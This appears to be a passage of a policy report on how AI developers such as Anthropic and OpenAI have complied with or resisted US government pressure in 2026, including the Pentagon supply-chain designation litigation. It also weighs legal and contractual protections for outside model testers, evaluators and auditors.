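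The lack of reports of Chinese developers resisting officials is therefore weak evidence that they always comply. Suppose developers in each country resist ten government requests, and reporters learn of half the American cases but only one in twenty of the Chinese ones. Readers would hear of about five American refusals and probably no Chinese ones. In reality, Chinese companies may well resist less often, because a quarrel with their regulators could harm them more. The reported move from travel advice to required approval might mean that some researchers had ignored the advice, but officials could also have tightened the limits after the Manus sale even if everyone had followed it.

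## When developers comply and when they resist

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, and in March it sued. In June OpenAI let the White House approve the first users of GPT-5.6 and objected only mildly. Other disputes have ended in a bargain or in the developer complying without complaint.

A developer complies fully when it does what officials ask without objecting. Alibaba Cloud came close to this in 2021, when it admitted its lapse over the Log4j flaw and promised to do better. OpenAI complied under protest over GPT-5.6, accepting the limits but objecting to them. A developer that bargains offers officials something in return for a softer demand, as Anthropic did to end the export controls on Fable 5. If a developer refuses, officials decide whether to punish it, and if they do, it can ask a court to undo the penalty. A developer can also lobby to change the underlying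 policy, even if officials have asked nothing of it.

Companies often mix these responses. In the Fable 5 dispute Anthropic argued with officials, obeyed the order, criticised it in public and then bargained.

| What officials asked | Who asked | Lever | Public or private | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report software flaws promptly (2021) | China's industry ministry (MIIT) | A partnership, which MIIT suspended for six months | Private, then in the press | Alibaba Cloud admitted a lapse and promised to comply | Two of its services signed an MIIT pact in 2026 |
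| Allow "all lawful uses" of Claude (February 2026) | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Contracts, a supply-chain designation, the Defense Production Act | Private meeting, then public posts | Anthropic refused and sued | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, and courts disagreed |
| Take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | White House and Commerce officials | Export licences | Private calls and a private letter | Anthropic missed the deadline, obeyed the order and bargained | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
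| Limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners (June 2026) | The White House | None stated, but Commerce had just used export controls on Anthropic | Private, then in the press | OpenAI complied under protest | OpenAI released the model on 9 July |
| Stop publishing model assessments (June 2026) | White House officials, to CAISI | Authority over a government agency | Private, then in the press | OpenAI lobbied for CAISI | CAISI issued two more assessments, then reportedly stopped |
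| Let US agencies test new models before UK AISI (by September 2026) | ONCD | None known | Private, then in the press | Anthropic apparently complied; OpenAI's response is unclear | Washington reportedly dropped the request by 11 October |

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use Claude and did not involve outside testers. It is still the best evidence of what the government can do to a developer that refuses its demands, because the lawsuits forced officials to explain their reasons in writing.

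The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 it had Claude Gov, a version for national security work whose terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not then regard these limits as a security risk, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

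That autumn Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

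On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. This is an easy case under the four factors that American appeals courts use to identify coercion, because an official with great authority named the penalty and set a deadline. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

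A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted a response calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordering every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, no American company had received the designation before.

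Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had no legal basis. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." Yet Anthropic said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. Some of those customers were probably reacting to the president's order or the formal designation, but a company with military contracts had good reason to take Hegseth's post seriously.

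On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated 3 March, which designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One, from 2011, covers sensitive defence systems. The other is a 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in a district court in California.

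| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the 2011 law | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to hear the case quickly | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
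| 27 August | California district court | Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |

Lin's March order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means. The government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

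### Why the two courts disagreed

In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused the 2011 law. The main document behind the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

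Lin also thought that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Soon after it, the department was still negotiating and wrote "we are very close here". Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. MeriTalk reported that the judgment permanently blocked the designation but again left the department free to choose another vendor.

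The D.C. Circuit case depended on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, whereas the 2011 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's good intentions made no difference because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

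Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", in a list that also includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should mean hostile or deceptive conduct. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. Her reading seems more natural, since it is odd to say that a company manipulates a product it openly sells with limits.

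The courts' conclusions about the two statutes are compatible because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling. But the courts conflict on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had prompted the government's measures. Katsas found no causal link and attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute, reasoning that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same years, because Claude Gov had included the two restrictions all along and officials had praised it.

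The breadth of the penalties is better evidence of who is right than their timing, since the department pressed for new terms in the same months that Anthropic took the argument to the press. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude but not why, to use Lin's example, the National Endowment for the Arts had to stop too. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, so its finding is easier to defend than it would be for Trump's order. Even for that exclusion, Michael's complaint about the press suggests that criticism played some part.

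The government also had a practical worry that didn't depend on Anthropic's speech. Michael said that in December 2025 the company's leaders had told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. No military would want to make such a call during an operation. But the department could have avoided that by switching suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

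Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, with all its judges if necessary. Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the petition on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

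No court has ever suspended the designation under the 2018 law, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude while Anthropic was winning in California. Lin's rulings protect the company's other business with the government and with defence contractors, but they haven't brought back the Pentagon as a customer.

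If the September ruling stands, it also gives officials a way to pressure other developers. The National Law Review warns that the government could designate a software company simply because the company can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon could fear designation in a dispute over something else, such as its choice of testers.

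### OpenAI's lobbying for CAISI

When officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing, the instruction did not apply to OpenAI, but the company stood to lose a testing partner it knew well. OpenAI and other companies talked to administration officials about CAISI's importance and about preserving its power, according to sources in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

OpenAI also publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, in a policy blueprint published in early June. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could run sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies.

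OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer testing by CAISI, a civilian body it had worked with since the Biden years. Analysts told the Journal that developers might have to change their release plans if they feared that national security officials would find a model risky and delay it. CAISI was less likely to delay a release. The company may also have believed that CAISI did good work.

The administration was divided over who should run the tests, and David Sacks was warning that overzealous testing by any agency could hinder innovation. OpenAI could therefore support one group of officials without opposing the White House as a whole, which made lobbying less risky than refusing a request.

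It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's lobbying worked. CAISI survived and kept testing, as the company wanted, but its public reports stopped. Nobody has traced either outcome to OpenAI. The Journal describes the company as defending CAISI's role, which does not necessarily mean it asked for the public reports to resume.

### What might explain the differences

Developers do not always give way when officials have a ready means of pressure. OpenAI gave way over GPT-5.6, soon after the Commerce Department had shown that it could effectively close down a model with one letter. But Anthropic refused Hegseth after he had named two possible penalties and set a deadline three days away.

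Developers also have reason to comply when resisting would **delay a release**, because they lose sales and ground to rivals while a model waits. OpenAI's decision to accept limits on GPT-5.6 as a route to a public launch fits this pattern. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic resisted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is right, a short pause would have spared the company an 18-day shutdown. Anthropic may not have believed that officials would go so far over what it considered a minor flaw.

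A developer planning a share offering has a reason to settle disputes quickly, since investors dislike uncertainty. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic filed confidentially for an offering on 1 June and was considering a listing as early as October. Its concessions over Fable 5 fit that explanation, but some of its other conduct does not. It let the government's deadline pass on 12 June, less than two weeks after filing, and continued its case against the Pentagon into October.

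**A clear legal ground to refuse** helped Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. No supplier has to accept a customer's terms, and Lin noted that everyone agreed the department could buy elsewhere. Trump's June order had only asked developers to cooperate, so OpenAI's legal position over GPT-5.6 was about as strong, but OpenAI complied.

A good legal argument is also less useful if a court can't act in time. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued and delayed its effect by another seven. If a suit over Fable 5 had also taken 24 days, the export controls would have ended before an order took effect. Hegseth and Trump had described their bans as final, so Anthropic had much less to gain by waiting for them to change their minds.

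**Rivals' conduct** can make resistance look dangerous or pointless. When the White House approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6, the company had just seen Anthropic lose two models. In February, Hegseth tried to pressure Anthropic by telling Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, but Anthropic did not give in.

**Publicity** can reward a company for refusing. In weighing the harm to Anthropic in April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) cited Amodei's message to staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that their app was second in the App Store. It also cited an article suggesting that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might prove to be excellent marketing. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reported to have publicly rejected the request about British testers after Politico revealed it.

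Publicity can also increase the penalty. On Lin's account, the government went beyond cancelling contracts precisely because Anthropic had criticised it in the press.

Finally, a developer gives up little by complying when it has **its own reasons to want the limit**. Anthropic had restricted Mythos from the start because it was concerned about hacking, so it may not have minded limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. But OpenAI accepted an arrangement over GPT-5.6 that it plainly disliked.

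Half a dozen cases are too few to test seven explanations, especially when most involve the same two companies and the same administration. Several conditions were also present at once. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it faced a form of pressure the government had recently used, a delayed launch and a rival's cautionary example, and the record does not show which mattered most.

### A simple cost model

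Some of these conditions can be combined into a rough rule that a developer complies when the cost of complying is lower than the chance of a penalty multiplied by the penalty's size.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that complying would cost a developer 10 and the penalty for refusing would be 100. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of the penalty, refusing has an expected cost of 20, so it complies. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is 5, so it refuses. Complying and refusing have the same expected cost when the chance is 10%.

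A developer decides whether to comply based on how likely it thinks a penalty is, which may differ from what officials intend. Suppose a published rule allows a penalty only if a model fails a stated test, and the developer's lawyers put the chance of a penalty at 5%. Officials then replace the rule with a power to act on any "security concern". The lawyers now think officials are equally likely to use the power sparingly, with a 5% chance of a penalty, or freely, with a 35% chance. The average is 20%, which is high enough that the developer complies, even if officials never meant to be stricter than before.

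A visible penalty against one company has a similar effect on the others. If OpenAI's managers had put the chance of an export order at 5% before 12 June and at 20% afterwards, they would have answered the same polite request differently, without officials having to threaten the company.

The model is discouraging for outside testers, because a developer may lose very little by dropping one or asking for a different one. If that loss is 1 and the penalty is still 100, the developer complies whenever it sees more than a 1% chance of a penalty. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a poor guide to how it would respond to a quiet complaint about a red-teamer, because it had far more at stake in the contract.

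The model leaves out repeated dealings. A developer that gives way once may invite further requests. If it expects three more like the first, complying costs 40 in total, and an expected penalty of 20 no longer justifies it. But officials who remember a refusal may be slower to approve the next model, which makes the penalty larger than it first appears.

Reputation also affects the decision. If refusing wins the developer customers worth 15, the expected cost of refusing falls from 20 to 5, and the developer refuses. The gain is hard to predict, though, and a company that has marketed itself as cautious may lose more by resisting a safety request than by resisting a military one.

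**Conviction** fits the model badly. Hegseth's threat was specific and credible. Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars in public-sector revenue for 2026, and it estimated that this revenue was at risk. The model predicts compliance unless the two restrictions were worth more to the company. Perhaps they were, since Anthropic told the court that dropping them would "undercut" its "core identity". But the model explains nothing if it can account for any refusal by assuming that the company had more to lose by complying. It works better when the company's reasons for complying and for refusing are both financial.

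It also assumes that a court can't undo a penalty. A developer that expects to win in court might give the penalty less weight but wouldn't ignore it. The D.C. Circuit judges pointed out in April that Anthropic could not recover its financial losses even if it won. A win could protect future sales but would not make up for the deals lost in the meantime.

### Why the record overstates resistance

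Outsiders are more likely to learn about resistance than compliance, because lawsuits produce court filings and developers that refuse often want the public to know why. When a developer quietly does what an official asked on the phone, outsiders usually see no evidence of it. Both sides may prefer to keep it private, since the official avoids an argument about coercion and the company avoids looking weak.

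The distortion can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials make 20 requests, and developers obey 16 and resist four. If reporters learn of three refusals but only two cases of compliance, developers resisted in three of the five publicly known cases, or 60%, although they resisted 20% of all requests.

Some compliance becomes public, especially when customers can see its effects. People waiting for GPT-5.6 would have wanted an explanation, so Altman said publicly in June that OpenAI was limiting the model at the government's request. A company that replaces a red-teamer at the government's request doesn't have to explain the change to customers, and the red-teamer may know only that someone else got the work.

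There is no documented case of a developer dropping a named tester because an official asked it to. This is some evidence that such requests are rare, since former employees and rejected testers do talk to reporters. But it is weaker evidence than the absence of a second lawsuit like Anthropic's would be, because lawsuits are public and an official can make a request in a private phone call.

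## Rules that could protect outside testing

A developer that drops a tester after a call from an official usually breaks no rule and leaves no record. Most proposals would either forbid this or require the developer to record it, but few protect all three of testers, access and publication.

| Protection | People who test | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for researchers | Yes | Released models only | Yes, if they follow disclosure rules |
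| Shared security standards | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluators' contracts | No | For the length of the contract | Yes |
| Log of government requests | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Bills against jawboning | Possibly | Doubtful | Yes |
| State disclosure laws | Some employees, not outsiders | No | The developer's own summaries |
| Illinois audits | No | Auditors only | The audit report |
| EU AI Act and code | External evaluators | Yes, for models sold in the EU | Summaries |
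| US order of June 2026 | No | US agencies | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | The promised auditor | Unclear |

### Safe harbours

An academic who jailbreaks a released model may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and can lose her account or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven developers and knew of four, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

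More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour for outside AI research. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. But Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so either company could change its mind under government pressure. Longpre and colleagues wanted courts to be able to judge a researcher's conduct afterwards, and suggested that universities or non-profits could authorise researchers' accounts.

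Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not gain protection merely by posing as researchers, because it depends on what people do, and someone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules never qualifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that researchers must not misuse sensitive information, and that developers need not wait for legislation to promise not to retaliate. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the OECD and the EU also support immunity for researchers who follow an authorised disclosure process.

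A safe harbour would not have changed any of the documented government cases. A company's promise not to sue can't lift an export order, and the 2024 proposal covers only released models, so it would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The proposal also doesn't bind prosecutors, although the US Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to charge good-faith security researchers. The proposal would help most if an official asked a developer to close a critic's account. If the critic's university had authorised the account, the developer would have to overrule the university and answer the critic's appeal.

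### Security standards for access

Officials and developers can both justify excluding a tester by citing the risk of a leak. A shared standard would let the tester show that it had dealt with that risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes one. The paper was written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, and is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

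Their framework gives indicative ratings of the risks posed by different kinds of access. A tester who can only send prompts poses a high risk of getting around the safeguards but a medium risk of stealing the model. One who can read the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, poses a high risk of theft. The framework also matches each risk with controls, such as login details that expire automatically, logged sessions and secure environments that nobody can copy weights out of.

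With such a standard in place, UK AISI could have responded in September to worries about leaks by showing that it met the same conditions as the American testers. This might not have been enough, because the official who defended the White House request also stressed that the companies were American. RUSI's framework would also need to be extended to government testers, because Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers.

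A security standard can also give officials a new way to exclude people. The proposed controls include screening staff and linking access to security clearances, and an official could insist on a clearance that a critic could not get. The best safeguard is to publish the criteria, base them on how a tester handles the model, and give anyone refused a written reason. These steps would not help a foreign doctoral student under an order like the June letter to Anthropic, because her access would depend on her citizenship.

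### Contracts that protect conclusions

METR's October agreement with Anthropic already has much of what an evaluator needs, including the right to publish without approval and to describe any redactions. Other evaluators could ask for the same terms, plus a clause requiring the developer to mark any redaction that a government official had requested and to state in writing whether an official had asked it to end the evaluator's access.

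A report might label nine of its 12 redactions as protecting trade secrets, two as protecting customers and one as following a government request. Readers wouldn't know what the last passage contained, but a journalist or a senator would know to ask about it. An evaluator who lost access would also have a dated document to show a court, which most excluded testers lack.

A rule requiring redactions to be marked would have changed what the public learned from the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had removed. The rule would not have helped with CAISI's unpublished assessments, because CAISI's staff work for the government.

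Developers may object that evaluators with the final say over what they publish will reveal trade secrets, and may respond by showing them less. Anthropic's agreement suggests that narrow redaction rights can settle this concern, at least with an evaluator the company trusts. Smaller evaluators have less bargaining power, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A contract also can't override a lawful secrecy order, and the developer may decline to renew the contract.

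### A public log of government requests

Google began publishing figures on government requests for user data and content removal in 2010, and other internet companies followed. AI developers could do the same for government requests about outside testers, their access and their findings. A useful entry would give the date, the office, what the official wanted, any legal power or penalty the official mentioned, and the developer's response. Developers could delay sensitive entries or report only rough numbers, as American companies do with national security demands for user data.

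A single dated entry could settle much of the argument over Mythos 5.1, because outsiders don't know whether ONCD made its request before the launch on 1 September. An entry from August would make the request a likely cause, while one from late September would rule it out.

The main objection to logging officials' requests is that they would telephone instead. A good rule would therefore cover requests in any form and require employees to write a note after each call. Such notes would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, in which Anthropic and the administration disagree about when the talks began and what officials demanded. They would still be one side's account, but they would have been written before either side knew how the dispute would end.

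If logging contacts with officials is voluntary, a company that wants good relations with them can leave out embarrassing entries. A legal duty to keep the log, with penalties, would make omissions riskier. It would also let employees tell an official at the start of a call that they have to log it, without seeming hostile, and some officials would then decide not to make their request.

### Bills against jawboning

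Congress could instead restrict the officials. In March 2023 the House of Representatives passed the Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act, which would have barred federal employees from using their positions to get lawful speech removed from online services. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Senator Ted Cruz said in October 2025 that he would introduce a bill to let people sue officials over such pressure. No federal bill of this kind appears to have become law.

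A right to sue would fill a gap, because the Supreme Court has refused to allow damages claims against federal officials for retaliation against speech. But a tester would still have to prove that an official's call led the developer to exclude her, so the right would be much more useful if developers also had to log calls from officials. Bills written for social media would also apply better to a deleted finding than to a delayed test.

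Critics of such bills worry that officials would stop giving companies useful warnings, for example about a foreign attack. A narrower law could let officials warn and criticise freely, provided they record any request to remove a finding or exclude a tester.

### What the disclosure laws require

| Law | Main duty | Start date | What developers may withhold | Use against an informal request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
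| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | Good against cutting a required result, weak on access |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same | 1 January 2027 | The same | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar disclosures and an annual outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Probably similar | Better, because an auditor may find out |
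| EU AI Act and code | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks; code signatories use outside evaluators | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Good for models sold in the EU |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so it applied throughout that year's disputes. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), when such a company deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count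 as deploying it, so a developer can share a model with testers without triggering these duties.

If an official phones a developer and asks it to leave an embarrassing result out of a system card, the developer could reply that SB 53 requires a summary of its results and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These exceptions don't cover embarrassment or a request made by phone.

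If an official cited national security, the developer would have a better excuse for complying. It would still have to describe and justify the redaction, as far as the security concern allowed, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A federal agency might also avoid SB 53 through a contract, since the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

SB 53 is much less useful for defending a tester's access. It requires developers to report how far outsiders were involved in testing, but not to involve any. Anthropic could therefore describe what American testers did with Mythos 5.1 without explaining why UK AISI wasn't involved.

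A developer could use SB 53 to protect outside testing by promising in its safety framework that a foreign institute would test every major model before release. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping the institute would be a violation. The company could remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If an official privately asked the company to remove it, the company would therefore still have to explain the change publicly, though its explanation might not be honest.

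The penalty is too small to make a reluctant company refuse an official. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In a hypothetical case where refusing carried a 5% chance of losing $100 million, the expected loss would be $5 million, five times the maximum penalty. The law is more useful to a company that already wants to refuse and needs a reason to give.

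SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, but not outside testers. A late amendment removed contractors, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The law protects employees only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It wouldn't have covered the messages that OpenAI's dismissed researchers sent to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator. It could cover an employee who told the attorney general that her company had dropped a required result after a call from the federal government.

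New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It has nearly the same publication duties and redaction rules as SB 53, but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omitted outside audits and whistleblower protections.

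New York's law could also give state officials a new way to pressure developers. The State Senate's amending bill gives enforcement duties to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency Maria Vullo once ran. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office before operating a frontier model in the state. This gives officials less power than an export licence would, because developers have to file the statement but don't need permission.

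The disclosure laws in California and New York require only summaries of test results and allow companies to redact dangerous details. These limits weaken opponents' argument that published test results help attackers.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Most other provisions start a year earlier, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The exceptions are probably close to California's, because Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the act is substantially modelled on SB 53.

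The audits check whether a company complies with its obligations, not how well its models withstand attack. An auditor could still discover that a developer had promised an outside test and then cancelled it, and could ask why. If an official wanted the cancellation kept quiet, the developer's lawyer could point out that an auditor might find it. None of this could have affected the 2026 cases, since the first audits are more than a year away.

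The usual objection to outside audits is that a company will choose an auditor who is unlikely to cause trouble. Illinois tries to prevent this with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and it requires publication of the audit report. It could go further by having a regulator assign the auditor, but that would give officials influence over the choice. A fixed term of several years might be better, because neither the company nor an official could easily remove an auditor after a bad report.

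Audits have political support even though the other state laws don't require them. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The final law does not require them.

### The European rules

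The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to red-team them and assess systemic risks. It doesn't set minimum conditions for outside researchers' access, as Harrington and Vermeulen pointed out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). But it lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand the access they need. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has this legal power.

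The act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers testers more. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, though the company still selects the evaluators.

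If an American developer told a White House official that it needed outside evaluators to meet its European commitments, the official could answer that it should use American ones or keep the model out of Europe. The European rules probably would not have helped ENISA or UK AISI with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially restricted that model to American organisations and the act applies to models on the EU market. The rules would help much more once a developer wanted to sell its model there, since giving up European customers is expensive.

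### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of new models by US agencies. The order gives outside testers no rights and may give officials more control over who sees a model first. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the framework might specify which businesses could use a model before the government's review.

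Accounts also differ on when the government would get its 30 days of early access. SiliconANGLE reports that it would be the 30 days before public release, while R&D World reports that it would be the 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. UK AISI could test at the same time as the Americans under the first account, but might have to wait a month under the second. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

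Supporters of a voluntary review can fairly say that it is quicker to set up than a law and easier to change as models improve. But a developer may not feel free to decline when the same government controls export licences. Publishing the text of the agreement would help. If it set a firm 30-day limit, a developer could tell an official on day 31 that the agreed time was over and that it was giving the model to other testers.

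The accord that leading developers reached with the White House in September promises an outside auditor, but it too is voluntary. It may already have helped, since OpenAI partly credited it for the embedded evaluators the company announced in November. But a company might choose a friendly auditor. Officials might also complain about an auditor they dislike, as someone close to the administration did about Katie Moussouris, and press the company to avoid that auditor. Published rules on who appoints the auditor, who can dismiss it and what it may publish would reduce both risks. Without them, Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules would give a developer a firmer argument for defending its choice, but not until 2028.
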